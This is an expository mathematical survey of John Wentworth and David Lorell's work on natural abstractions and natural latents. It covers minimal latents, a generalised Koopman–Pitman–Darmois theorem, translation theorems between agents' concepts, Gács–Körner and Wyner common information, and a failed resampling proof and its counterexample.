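In December 2022 Wentworth considered abstraction from the perspective of a mind. A child who has seen many trees could use a latent variable, roughly the general facts about trees, to explain what the trees have in common. Given those facts, one tree should reveal nothing more about another. Many latents meet this requirement, including silly ones such as a complete description of every tree in the world, because somebody who already knows everything about all trees can learn nothing more from any of them.

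A minimal latent, Λ*, meets the requirement with as little information as possible. It has to make the observables conditionally independent, and for every other latent Λ that also does so, there must be a Markov chain

Λ* → Λ → X.

The chain means that Λ contains all the information Λ* provides about the observables. If two people modelled trees with very different latents, each of which made the trees independent, both latents would contain the minimal one. The minimal latent would therefore be an obvious candidate for the meaning of a shared word.

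The silly latents help show that Λ* contains only redundant information. With two observables, X1 is itself a latent that makes the pair independent, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. So all the information in Λ* about the pair must be in X1. For the same reason it must all be in X2, which makes it redundant. With n observables, all of them except X_i together form a latent that meets the independence requirement, because once they are known, only X_i is still uncertain. Everything in Λ* must therefore be available from the other observables without X_i. This is true for every i, so resampling one observable at a time preserves Λ*, and Λ* is a function of F.

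Often, however, no minimal latent exists. For example, two flips of the coin from the bag have none. Either result of the first flip can occur with either result of the second, so no fact can be determined with certainty from each flip alone. Λ* would therefore have to carry no information about the flips, but then it would not make them independent, because they share 0.32 bits. But with 1,000 flips, any 999 of them identify the coin almost beyond doubt, and the coin's identity is very nearly a minimal latent.

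Wentworth's remedy was to relax the independence requirement. He also had a second reason for doing so: two oaks share more than the general facts about trees, and a general concept of a tree should leave out those extra similarities. The new version assumes infinitely many observables and requires that, given the latent, any finite group of them be nearly independent of all but finitely many of the others. The silly latent is now the complete set of observables minus any finite group. Λ* must therefore be recoverable after any finite group is removed, so a fact that only two trees share is no longer part of the concept. Wentworth argued that such a latent exists in systems where each variable interacts directly with a limited number of neighbours. He expected it to exist more widely but had neither a proof nor a sketch of one.

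In the 2023 distillation, the whole minimal-latent argument was still an informal sketch. Wentworth and Lorell later developed natural latents, which avoid part of the difficulty by using conditions that can hold to within a stated error.

By the end of 2022 Wentworth had three descriptions of an abstraction, based on distance, resampling and minimal latents, and arguments that they coincide for large systems with local interactions. He considered this agreement one of his main pieces of mathematical evidence. It is encouraging, but probably less so than three independent discoveries would be. All three descriptions pick out information that survives perfectly when part of the system is missing, so their agreement in the perfect case isn't very surprising. Wentworth said he didn't know whether the distance and resampling versions still match under realistic approximations.

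### A standard form for the details

Someone with the right summary still needs a way to represent what it implies. Given a gear's rotation, the motions of all its atoms still follow a probability distribution, which could in principle have any shape. Wentworth hoped to show that this distribution nearly always has the same convenient shape. His hope came from the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which three statisticians found independently in the 1930s.

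The original theorem concerns repeated measurements. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, nobody needs to store every measurement, because two numbers, the sample's own mean and variance, contain all the evidence. They are still enough after a million measurements. The theorem identifies the cases in which a summary of fixed length is possible. If the measurements X1, …, Xn are independent and come from the same distribution, which depends on an unknown Θ, there is such a summary only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family:

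P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σ g(X_i) ) · Π h(X_i).

Here Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the summary is the sum of the g(X_i). A coin that lands heads with probability p is a simple case. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let k be the number of heads in n flips. The probability of a particular sequence is

p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) = (1 − p)^n · exp( k · ln(p / (1 − p)) ).

The data appear in this expression only through k, which is why the number of heads was a sufficient statistic for the coin from the bag.

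The theorem requires that the set of possible measurements not depend on Θ. For example, if the measurements are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown upper limit, the largest one contains all the evidence about the limit, even though this distribution is not in the exponential family. The summary also has to be a smooth function of the data. Otherwise someone could pack any number of measurements into a single number by interleaving their digits, and the length of a summary would not limit how much information it holds.

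Wentworth's generalisation drops the assumption that the measurements are independent or come from the same distribution. The variables only have to be sparsely connected, which means that each one interacts directly with just a few others. Suppose that a summary G(X) made of D numbers contains everything that X1, …, Xn reveal about Θ. Then the distribution must have the form

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( U(Θ) · Σ g_i ) · Π P_i(Θ₀) · Π P_j(Θ).

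Each factor P_i is the probability of the variable X_i given the variables that directly influence it, and g_i is a function of those same variables. Θ₀ is an arbitrary fixed value of Θ. The sum and the first product run over the ordinary variables, which depend on Θ only through the exponential. The last product runs over a set of exceptions, which can depend on Θ in any way.

The exceptions are tolerable because there are few of them. If no variable has more than K others in its immediate neighbourhood, there are fewer than K²·D exceptions. In Wentworth's example, a network wired like a circuit of NAND gates, K is 6, so the limit is 36·D. With a summary of ten numbers (D = 10), fewer than 360 out of a million variables could be exceptions.

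To prove the theorem, Wentworth takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the data under Θ and its probability under the reference value Θ₀. Because the system is sparse, this logarithm is a sum of many small terms, each involving only a few neighbouring variables. The D numbers in G(X) must be enough to calculate the whole sum for every value of Θ. So at most D variables, together with their surroundings, can affect the sum in an unrestricted way, and everything else can affect it only through at most D running totals. Leon Lang wrote out a formal proof for the distillation, with some technical conditions still to be clarified, and extended the theorem to networks whose connections have no direction.

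### Why the link to abstraction failed

An example from statistical physics suggested that the theorem was connected to abstraction. The Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution for a gas has the exponential form in the theorem and is also a maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one compatible with the gas's average energy. Wentworth conjectured that the details of most systems, given their natural abstractions, follow a distribution of this kind. If so, an algorithm could store an abstraction as a short list of features and weights instead of an enormous table of probabilities, which would make finding abstractions in a simulated world far more practical.

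To derive this from the generalised theorem, Wentworth substituted the final state of resampling, X′, for the data and the starting state, X, for the unknown Θ. The information that resampling preserves, F(X′), became the summary. The theorem then applies if F consists of far fewer numbers than the system has variables, and if X′ is sparsely connected once X is known. Nobody had proved the first condition. The second was the claim that resampling keeps interactions local, and the argument failed when the proof of that claim did. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he now saw an 80% chance that the whole statement about maximum entropy was false, not just that its proof was wrong.

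Wentworth's one other argument starts from the Telephone theorem. Each step along the chain blends probability distributions, which tends to spread them out, so everything except a few conserved averages should end up as spread out as possible. He checked this numerically for some small systems, and it held, but he described the argument as hand-waving. It also covers information flow in only one direction, so it cannot show that the features are sums over many small parts of the system, as they are in a gas.

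Soares found a deeper problem that repairing the proof would not fix. In a long exchange with Wentworth, he distinguished Θ from G, which are easy to confuse. Θ is the information that makes distant parts of the world independent, such as the temperature of a gas. G is a short summary of what some local observations reveal about Θ, such as the reading of a thermometer that a few molecules have hit. Wentworth had been assuming that a small Θ implies the exponential form. Soares replied that the exponential form depends almost entirely on the existence of G.

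A small Θ doesn't guarantee a short summary of the data. Suppose that a measuring instrument's errors follow the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which enormous errors are fairly common. The true value, Θ, is a single number. But the Cauchy distribution isn't in the exponential family, so no smooth summary of fixed length keeps all the evidence about Θ, and keeping it all requires storing every measurement.

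According to Soares, short local summaries seem to be common, and the task is to explain why they exist and how to find them. A theorem that assumes G comes close to assuming its own conclusion. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap in the theorems and that he had repeatedly failed to distinguish G from Θ. This concession matters more than the failed proof because a theory of abstraction is supposed to explain where small summaries come from.

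*KPD is a weak obstruction*, a forum post that draws heavily on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, approaches short summaries by assuming only that the order of the data doesn't affect the conclusions an agent draws from them. It doesn't assume independence or a sparse network. The agent can then rewrite the data as a series of totals, such as the sum of the values, the sum of their squares and the sum of their cubes. If only the first few totals matter, the agent can store just those. The post also constructs models of this general type that follow power laws, in which extreme values are common, so exponential families may not be the only convenient form for abstractions. But the summary is short only because of the assumption that few totals matter, which is what Soares wanted someone to explain.

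## Natural latents: when one agent's concept is a function of another's

*On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World*, a 1975 article by the philosopher W. V. Quine, discusses theories that agree on every possible observation. One example, from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, compares a theory in which space is infinite and solid objects keep their size with one in which space is finite and objects shrink as they move away from its centre. Rulers shrink too, so no measurement could tell the theories apart. Another example swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. The result contradicts the original as written, but anyone who knows about the swap can translate one into the other.

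A person and an AI system might similarly predict the world equally well with concepts that differ only in name, or with concepts that have no counterpart in the other's model. The 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell gives conditions that guarantee a translation exists. Unlike the conditions for the minimal latents of 2022, these can hold approximately, and the theorems bound how much the errors can grow.

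### Two agents with the same predictions

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both have learned enough to agree about two observables, X1 and X2, down to the probability of every combination of values:

P(X1, X2 | Alice's model) = P(X1, X2 | Bob's model).

Alice and Bob can disagree about everything else. Alice explains the observables with a latent, Λ_A, and Bob uses another, Λ_B. Alice wants Λ_A to be a function of Λ_B, so that anyone who knows the value of Λ_B can work out the value of Λ_A. She also wants to know this without looking inside Bob's model, because Bob might be a neural network that nobody can read, or a scientist who hasn't been born yet. She therefore needs a property she can check in her own model that ensures Λ_A is a function of whatever latent Bob uses.

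No interesting latent could have this property if Bob could choose any latent. His might be tomorrow's weather on Mars, which has nothing to do with X1 or X2. The paper therefore requires each agent's latent to account for the whole relation between the two observables.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent **mediates** between X1 and X2 if they are conditionally independent given the latent. Measured as a KL divergence, the error works out to a conditional mutual information:

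mediation error = I(X1; X2 | Λ).

It is how much X1 still reveals about X2 to someone who already knows Λ. The identity of the coin from the bag mediates perfectly between two flips. So does the coin's identity combined with the weather on Mars, because adding irrelevant facts to a mediator doesn't make it worse.

A variable is **redundant** if either observable is enough to work it out:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

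The error is the uncertainty that remains after seeing one observable:

redundancy error = H(Λ | X1) or H(Λ | X2), whichever is larger.

The paper's example is a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches. The colour of the bicycle is redundant in so far as any one patch reveals it. (A looser definition, which allows the latent some randomness of its own, gives a weaker guarantee.)

A mediator must contain everything that X1 and X2 have in common, even partly, while a redundant variable may contain only what can be fully determined from either one alone. In their 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant, since it can be determined from either chunk, but it is too crude to mediate. The complete molecular state of one chunk mediates, but it can't be determined from the other chunk.

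A **natural latent** satisfies both conditions. For two chunks of gas in a fixed container, the temperature very nearly satisfies them. Either chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and chaos has made the remaining details of the chunks independent.

The two-bit chain from the Telephone theorem is another example. The clean bit is a natural latent between the starting state, X1, and the state ten steps later, X2. Its redundancy error is zero, and its mediation error is the 0.008 bits that survive in the noisy bit. If X2 is only one step later, the mediation error is 0.53 bits. The paper describes such Markov chains in general terms. When part of the state lasts and the rest scrambles quickly, the lasting part should be an approximate natural latent between distant times.

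### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The main theorem concerns two variables, Λ and Λ′, which can come from different models. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

This is because Λ contains all the information that X1 and X2 give about each other. Either observable alone is enough to work out Λ′, so the value of Λ′ is part of that shared information. Someone who knew only Λ could therefore work out Λ′.

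The proof bounds H(Λ′ | Λ), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, but a few lines of information theory are enough. The first step splits the uncertainty into a part that X1 would remove and a part that it would not:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1).

Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so the last term is at most H(Λ′ | X1), a redundancy error. The other term can only grow if X2 joins Λ′:

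I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X2; X1 | Λ) = I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ, X2).

On the right, the first term is the mediation error. The second is the information that X1 adds about Λ′ for someone who already knows Λ and X2. It cannot be more than the uncertainty that such a person still has about Λ′, which is at most H(Λ′ | X2). Putting the pieces together gives

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2).

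If all three errors are zero, nothing about Λ′ remains uncertain once Λ is known, so Λ′ is exactly a function of Λ. If they are small, Λ′ is nearly a function of Λ. The paper gives the bound as the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is slightly weaker when the two redundancy errors differ.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

A natural latent can play either role in this theorem, and each role gives a corollary.

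If Λ is natural and Λ″ is any other mediator, then Λ″ determines Λ, because Λ is redundant. Every mediator therefore contains at least as much information as Λ, which makes Λ the smallest mediator. This property defined the minimal latent in Wentworth's earlier work, and the proof now works with approximations.

Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines any other redundant variable Λ′. Every fact that can be learned from either observable alone is therefore a function of Λ, which makes Λ the largest redundant variable. In the gas, anyone who knows the temperature also knows whether it is above 50°C.

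If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other. For example, one might be a temperature in Celsius and the other an average energy per molecule, with a conversion table between them. As in Quine's swap of "electron" and "molecule", the two models use different labels for the same information. In the approximate case, the entropy of each latent given the other is at most the sum of the errors in the bound above.

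Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that these corollaries explain why many different systems might settle on natural latents. A system with limited memory that has to predict one part of the world from another should tend towards the smallest mediator. If a system's inputs are unreliable, it should tend towards facts it can recover from any of them. This is a plausible expectation about how systems develop, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

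### What Alice can guarantee

The paper's second theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the distribution of X1 and X2, and that both of their latents mediate. Alice can then guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, for every latent Bob might use, if and only if Λ_A is natural.

One direction is the first corollary. Λ_A is redundant and Λ_B mediates, so Λ_B determines Λ_A.

For the other direction, suppose Alice's guarantee covers every possible Bob. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 is a legitimate mediator, as in the earlier argument about minimal latents. Λ_A must therefore be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so Λ_A must be a function of X2 too. Together, these two facts are the redundancy condition. Λ_A already mediates by assumption, so it is a natural latent.

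The same argument works when the conditions hold only approximately. If Alice can guarantee her result to within ε bits, both of her redundancy errors are at most ε. Conversely, if her redundancy errors are at most ε and Bob's latent has a mediation error of δ, she can guarantee her result to within δ + 2ε bits.

The first direction doesn't depend on Alice's latent being a mediator. Any redundant variable will translate into Bob's model, even a crude one such as whether the gas is above 50°C. Mediation matters because Alice also wants a latent that explains her observations, and only the natural latent both explains everything and is sure to translate.

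The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Bob's latent might combine the bias of a coin with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day in 2033. Alice's concept of the bias is then a function of Bob's latent, but she cannot work out the rainfall. Translation in both directions requires both latents to be natural.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the theorem could help scientists tell which of their present concepts will survive the next change of theory, as Newton's theory of gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity. If a concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world that the present theory predicts correctly, any later theory that explains the relation between those parts must contain it. A scientist could check this condition without knowing anything about the later theory. By the same reasoning, if two speakers use words for natural latents, a translation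 would exist, although they would still have to find out which word goes with which latent.

### Sounds and paw prints

All of this is useful only if natural latents exist. In the exact case, they exist if and only if both observables determine some quantity, f1(X1) = f2(X2) (redundancy), and are independent given that quantity (mediation).

Suppose that either a dog or a cat visits a garden each night. Alice hears one sound (X1) and finds one paw print (X2). In this garden, dogs bark or growl and leave prints with claw marks, while cats meow or hiss and leave prints without them. The four possible combinations of sound and print are equally likely.

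| | Large, claws | Small, claws | Large, no claws | Small, no claws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bark** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Growl** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Meow** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **Hiss** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The table has two blocks, and the block label, "dog" or "cat", is an exact natural latent with 1 bit of entropy. Either the sound or the print alone identifies the animal, so both redundancy errors are zero. Once Alice knows that it was a dog, the sound doesn't help her predict the size of the print, so the mediation error is also zero.

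Now suppose that dogs that leave large prints tend to bark and dogs that leave small prints tend to growl. The four cells in the dog block change to

3/16, 1/16
1/16, 3/16.

The total probability of a dog is still one half, and each observable still reveals the species. But "dog" no longer mediates between the observables, because hearing a bark raises the chance of a large print from 50% to 75% even if Alice already knows that the animal is a dog. The sound gives 0.189 bits of information about the print when the visitor is a dog and none when it is a cat, so the mediation error averages about 0.094 bits.

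Bob could remove this error with a more detailed concept. He might think there are two equally common breeds of dog. The first breed barks 85% of the time and, independently of that, leaves large prints 85% of the time. For the second breed, both figures are 15%. These percentages reproduce the dog block exactly (apart from rounding), so breed, with "cat" as a third value, is an exact mediator. However, breed isn't redundant, because a bark is only fairly good evidence of it, and hearing the sound leaves an average of 0.30 bits of uncertainty.

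Bob's latent determines Alice's, since anyone who knows the breed knows that the animal is a dog. If Alice used breeds instead, the theorem would not guarantee that her concept could be found in Bob's model, because he might explain the garden in some other way.

### Common information

Information theorists had studied this structure for decades before anyone connected it with AI. They had two competing measures of the information two variables share. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) introduces the problem with two sets of pictures, one of aeroplanes and one of unicorns, all against the same blue sky. Intuitively, the common information is the number of bits needed to describe the sky.

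Peter Gács and János Körner proposed the first measure in 1973. It is the entropy of the largest exactly redundant variable, which is the largest variable that someone could calculate with certainty from either X1 alone or X2 alone.

We can find the Gács–Körner common information by listing the sounds on one side of a page and the prints on the other, then drawing a line between each sound and print that can occur together. A bark connects to both prints with claw marks, and both of those connect to a growl. No path leads from a bark to a meow. Two people who must always agree have to give the same answer at both ends of every line, so their answer can depend only on which connected group the sound and print belong to. In the garden, the groups are dogs and cats, and the common information is 1 bit.

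Aaron Wyner proposed the second measure in 1975. It is the smallest amount of information about the pair that any exact mediator can contain:

minimum of I(X1, X2; Λ) over all Λ with I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0.

The mutual information always lies between the two measures. Yu and Tan prove that all three are equal only when the observables are independent given their largest redundant variable, which is also the condition for an exact natural latent. In *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), Wang, Ishwar and Rane list several equivalent forms of this condition, including one that combines mediation with a form of redundancy. In cryptography, the distributions that satisfy it are the ones two people can generate together using only ordinary messages, without either learning anything extra about the other's result.

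*two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 post, draws the connection to natural latents and points out that the exact case is fragile. In the garden with equal cells, if the print comes from an animal of the other species in one case out of a hundred, every sound can occur with every print, so the pencil lines join everything into a single group.

| Version of the garden | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
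|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cells | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uneven dog block | 1 bit | 1.094 bits | 1.305 bits |
| Equal cells, 1% mix-ups | 0 bits | 0.919 bits | 0.990 bits |

The mix-ups destroy less than a tenth of the mutual information but all of the Gács–Körner common information. No exact natural latent remains, but the species that made the sound, Λ, is an approximate one. The sound determines Λ exactly, and the print leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. Given Λ, the particular sound and the print are still independent, so the mediation error is zero. Real observations nearly always involve some mix-ups, so the approximate theorems matter far more than the exact ones.

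Wyner's measure also limits how good an approximate natural latent can be. *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a sequel to the first post, derives an identity that holds for any latent and any pair of observables:

I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).

Each term on the left is the information one observable adds about the latent once the other is known. These terms are at most H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2), so the right-hand side is a lower bound on the sum of Wentworth and Lorell's two redundancy errors.

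For an exact mediator, the last term is zero and I(Λ; X1, X2) is at least Wyner's common information. The two redundancy errors must therefore add up to at least Wyner's common information minus the mutual information. In the garden with the uneven dog block, this difference is 0.21 bits, so any set of breeds that explains the garden completely must lose some redundancy.

### A thousand flips, twice

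Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of the bound. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 and X2 are the two batches of flips.

The bias mediates exactly, since the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and the second batch nearly always has the same median. With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first batch's median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That covers about 6% of the possible biases, and for those the uncertainty is roughly 1 bit. An exact calculation gives an average uncertainty of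 0.058 bits.

By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within 0 + 2 · 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because the error for the first batch is zero. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose, but it is still useful since the median has a full bit of entropy to begin with.

This example illustrates the theorem well, but the median isn't a natural latent. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, because if one batch has 700 heads, the other probably has about 700. The median captures less than one of these bits and leaves a mediation error of about 3 bits.

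The bias has the opposite problem, because a single run of rolls never fully determines it. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* considers two long runs from the same die. The second run doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimated bias, which is worth half a bit of information however long the runs are. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one run, but a rounded bias no longer explains everything the runs have in common. For a pair of measurements with normally distributed noise, the post calculates the best compromise between being recoverable from each measurement and explaining what the two share. As the measurements become more precise, the larger of the two shortfalls cannot be reduced below about a fifth of a bit.

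An error of a fifth of a bit is small when the observables share a lot of information. Two visible chunks of gas might each determine the temperature to one part in a billion, and would then share roughly 30 bits. But the error never disappears, unlike the error for the coin from the bag, which has only two possible identities. The theory seems to work best for concepts with a few distinct values, such as species, and somewhat less well for continuous quantities.

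The total number of heads in both batches, which Carol can count, is a very poor substitute for the unknown bias. Given the total, the number of heads in one batch fixes the number in the other, so the batches are now more closely related than before. The mediation error is about 5 bits, which is more than the information the batches shared to begin with. Wentworth and Lorell warn that most of the subtle mistakes people make with natural latents are of this kind. The last few digits of an exact count contain a lot of information about individual flips, and a good latent has to leave them out.

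### Why grouping helps

The errors depend heavily on the choice of observables. If X1 and X2 are single flips of the coin from the bag, the coin's identity mediates exactly, but one flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem then guarantees only that other mediators determine the coin to within 0.94 bits, which is almost no guarantee because the coin has just 1 bit of entropy.

If X1 and X2 are batches of ten flips, each batch leaves less than 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so the bound falls to about 0.005 bits. Mediation still holds exactly, because flips that are independent given the coin stay independent when Carol puts them into batches.

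The same applies to a system with many parts. One roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, so if each of 1,000 rolls counts as a separate observable, the redundancy condition fails for each of them. Another version of the theorems requires only that the latent be recoverable from all the observables except one. The die's bias approximately meets that condition, but the error bound in this version grows with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the second 500 as another, which avoids both problems.

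A drawback of grouping is that the latent then covers only what the groups have in common. If two neighbouring gas molecules in the same chunk affect each other, a natural latent between chunks will leave that relation out, though this is an advantage for someone interested in temperature.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee of translation depends on four assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2.
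- They divide the world into X1 and X2 in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture two regions separated in space or time, but the mathematics works for any division.
- Each agent's latent accounts for the whole relation between X1 and X2, at least approximately.
- Both agents use probabilistic models, and the two latents and the observables have a single joint distribution. In the exact case this comes for free, because Alice's latent is a function of X1.

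A reviewer of the 2023 post listed the need for shared observables and shared beliefs among the theory's main limitations. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. Alice has to find one over some pair of observables, and many pairs have none with small errors.

Finally, the theorem ignores computational limits, as Wentworth's early posts did. If Bob is a neural network, Λ_B could be its entire internal state. The theorem would then show that this state determines Alice's concept, but she would still have to work out how to extract the concept from it.

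## Stochastic and deterministic natural latents: a failed proof and its replacement

The translation theorem has a strong redundancy condition, which requires each observable alone to almost determine the latent's value. Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker condition in their first treatment of natural latents, in December 2023. Whether the difference mattered became one of the hardest mathematical questions in the agenda.

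### Two definitions

The looser condition defines a stochastic natural latent. Mediation, I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε, stays the same. Redundancy now means that once someone has seen one observable, the other tells them almost nothing more about the latent:

I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε.

They may still be very unsure what the latent's value is. A deterministic natural latent, the kind that Wentworth and Lorell use in their 2025 paper, rules this out by requiring H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε. The two kinds of error differ by a single term:

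H(Λ | X1) = I(Λ; X2 | X1) + H(Λ | X1, X2).

The last term is the uncertainty about the latent that remains once every observed variable is known. The deterministic definition includes this term in the error and the stochastic definition does not, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one.

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggested a homely example. The temperature of a room affects whether the mirror fogs up (X1) and whether you have goose pimples (X2). Suppose that the room has 32 equally likely temperatures and that both things happen at exactly the coldest 16. Given the temperature, the mirror tells you nothing more about your skin. Given the mirror, your skin tells you nothing more about the temperature. The temperature is therefore a perfect stochastic natural latent, although you still have 4 bits of uncertainty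 about it after looking at both. "Cold or warm" is a perfect deterministic one. (As another reader pointed out, the example works only if the mirror and the skin respond at about the same temperatures.)

The bias of Carol's coin is a similar but less neat case. Suppose the bias has 20 binary digits, with every value equally likely. A batch of 1,000 flips leaves about 15.6 bits of uncertainty about the bias, and a second batch removes only another half bit. The stochastic redundancy error is therefore 0.5 bits and the deterministic one 15.6. Each further digit adds one bit to the deterministic error and almost nothing to the stochastic one.

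Those extra digits mean that translation isn't guaranteed. If Alice's latent is the exact temperature and Bob's is "cold or warm", both are stochastic natural latents over the same observables, but Alice's is not a function of Bob's. Bob could draw a random temperature with the right probabilities, but he couldn't work out the actual one. Alice could also add a private coin flip to her latent without increasing any of its stochastic errors. The deterministic conditions rule out such additions, so any two deterministic natural latents over the same observables approximately determine each other.

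Stochastic natural latents are easier to find, though. Under each of the three conditions, one of the variables X1, X2 and Λ makes the other two independent. Wentworth and Lorell noted that one could search a dataset for triples of variables that meet all three conditions. It would be convenient if each such triple guaranteed that a deterministic latent also existed.

### The conjecture

On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that whenever two observables have a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε, they also have a deterministic one with errors of roughly ε. The bound could exceed ε by a factor of two or three, but it had to shrink to zero along with ε and hold for large errors as well as tiny ones.

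If the errors are exactly zero, the conjecture is easy to prove, because a block label like "dog" or "cat" in the garden is then the deterministic latent.

Carol's coin shows why the approximate case is harder. Any number of heads in one batch can occur with any number in the other, so the table has no separate blocks. Rounding the bias is the obvious remedy, but it trades mediation against redundancy. A proof based on rounding would have to show that a good compromise exists for every pair of observables, including pairs with nothing like digits to round.

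### The proof of August 2025

Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had solved the problem themselves, with a factor of 9. Their proof combined resampling with an argument about optimal latents.

Resampling makes one of the redundancy conditions exactly true. In the bathroom example, you look only at the mirror, then draw a new temperature at random from those that go with its state. The new temperature depends on the mirror alone, so what you feel on your skin gives you no further information about it. But the redraw could make the other two errors much larger. A lemma from Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, was supposed to limit this growth to a factor of 9. Because the three conditions have the same form, the lemma covered both the mediation error and the remaining redundancy error.

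The rest of the proof improves the resampled latent until it is Pareto-optimal, which means that no change can reduce one of its three errors without increasing another. The error that was already zero stays at zero. Calculus then shows that if two values of the latent can both occur with the same state of the mirror, they must imply the same predictions about the skin, so merging them doesn't increase any of the errors. Once all such values have been merged, each state of the mirror goes with just one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of the mirror. Here the merging would probably leave two groups, the temperatures at which the mirror fogs and the temperatures at which it doesn't.

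Wentworth and Lorell called this "a big and very welcome surprise" because the simple structure of the exact case also appeared in distributions with no exact natural latent. They planned to largely abandon stochastic latents and expected to rely on the theorem in nearly all their later work.

### The step that broke

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty as part of a project at Dovetail. The proof came out just before they started, so they decided to work through it and improve the constant instead. After about 20 hours, they found a fatal flaw in the resampling lemma.

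The lemma's proof begins by shrinking all the errors. It replaces the latent with one that shows the original value, say, one time in a million and is otherwise blank. This makes every error a millionth of its original size. If the lemma failed for large errors, it would therefore also fail for tiny ones, so proving it for tiny errors is enough.

For two distributions that are very close, the KL divergence is approximately twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. Straight-line distances are much easier to work with because the distance from start to finish is never more than the sum of the steps along the way. The proof takes three steps, each of length at most √ε in suitable units, so the total distance is at most 3√ε. Squaring this gives the factor of 9.

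The proof fails because the approximation requires the two probabilities to be "close together" in the sense that their *ratio* is near 1. The shrinking trick reduces both probabilities by the same factor, so their difference becomes tiny but their ratio doesn't change. If one distribution makes a rare outcome a thousand times likelier than the other does, the approximation gives less than a third of the true divergence, however rare the outcome is.

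Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample, in which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it to show that the factor had no upper limit, so the lemma could not be fixed by using a larger constant. Gillen was at first convinced that the counterexample was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for the bug. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own experiments and dismissed them as numerical errors.

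Wentworth and Lorell soon put the chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory above 80%, which looks too pessimistic in hindsight. The flaw doesn't affect the translation theorem, whose proof uses the deterministic definition from the start and involves no resampling. The conjecture could also still be true, because the lemma's failure rules out only one way of proving it. On 31 October 2025 Lorell proved a version of the lemma for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and so stays bounded even when an outcome has almost no probability under one of them. In that version, no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. But the agenda's other results use the KL divergence, and for that measure the conjecture remained open.

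### How much can randomness help?

Gillen and Harwood then tried to prove the conjecture themselves. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes two deterministic latents that exist for any pair of observables. A constant latent is trivially redundant, and its only error is the mutual information I(X1; X2), which is small when the observables are nearly independent. A latent that copies X1 mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X1 | X2), which is small when the observables nearly determine each other.

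The worst case lies in between. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be X flipped with probability q = 0.11. X and Y share 0.50 bits of information, and each leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the other. The constant latent and a latent that copies one of the variables therefore both have a total error of 0.50 bits, and no deterministic latent does noticeably better.

A random latent can reduce the total error by a factor of 1.82. When X and Y agree, it takes their common value 95% of the time and the opposite value 5% of the time. When they disagree, it takes either value with equal probability. Its mediation error is 0.070 bits and its redundancy errors are 0.103 bits each, for a total of 0.275 bits.

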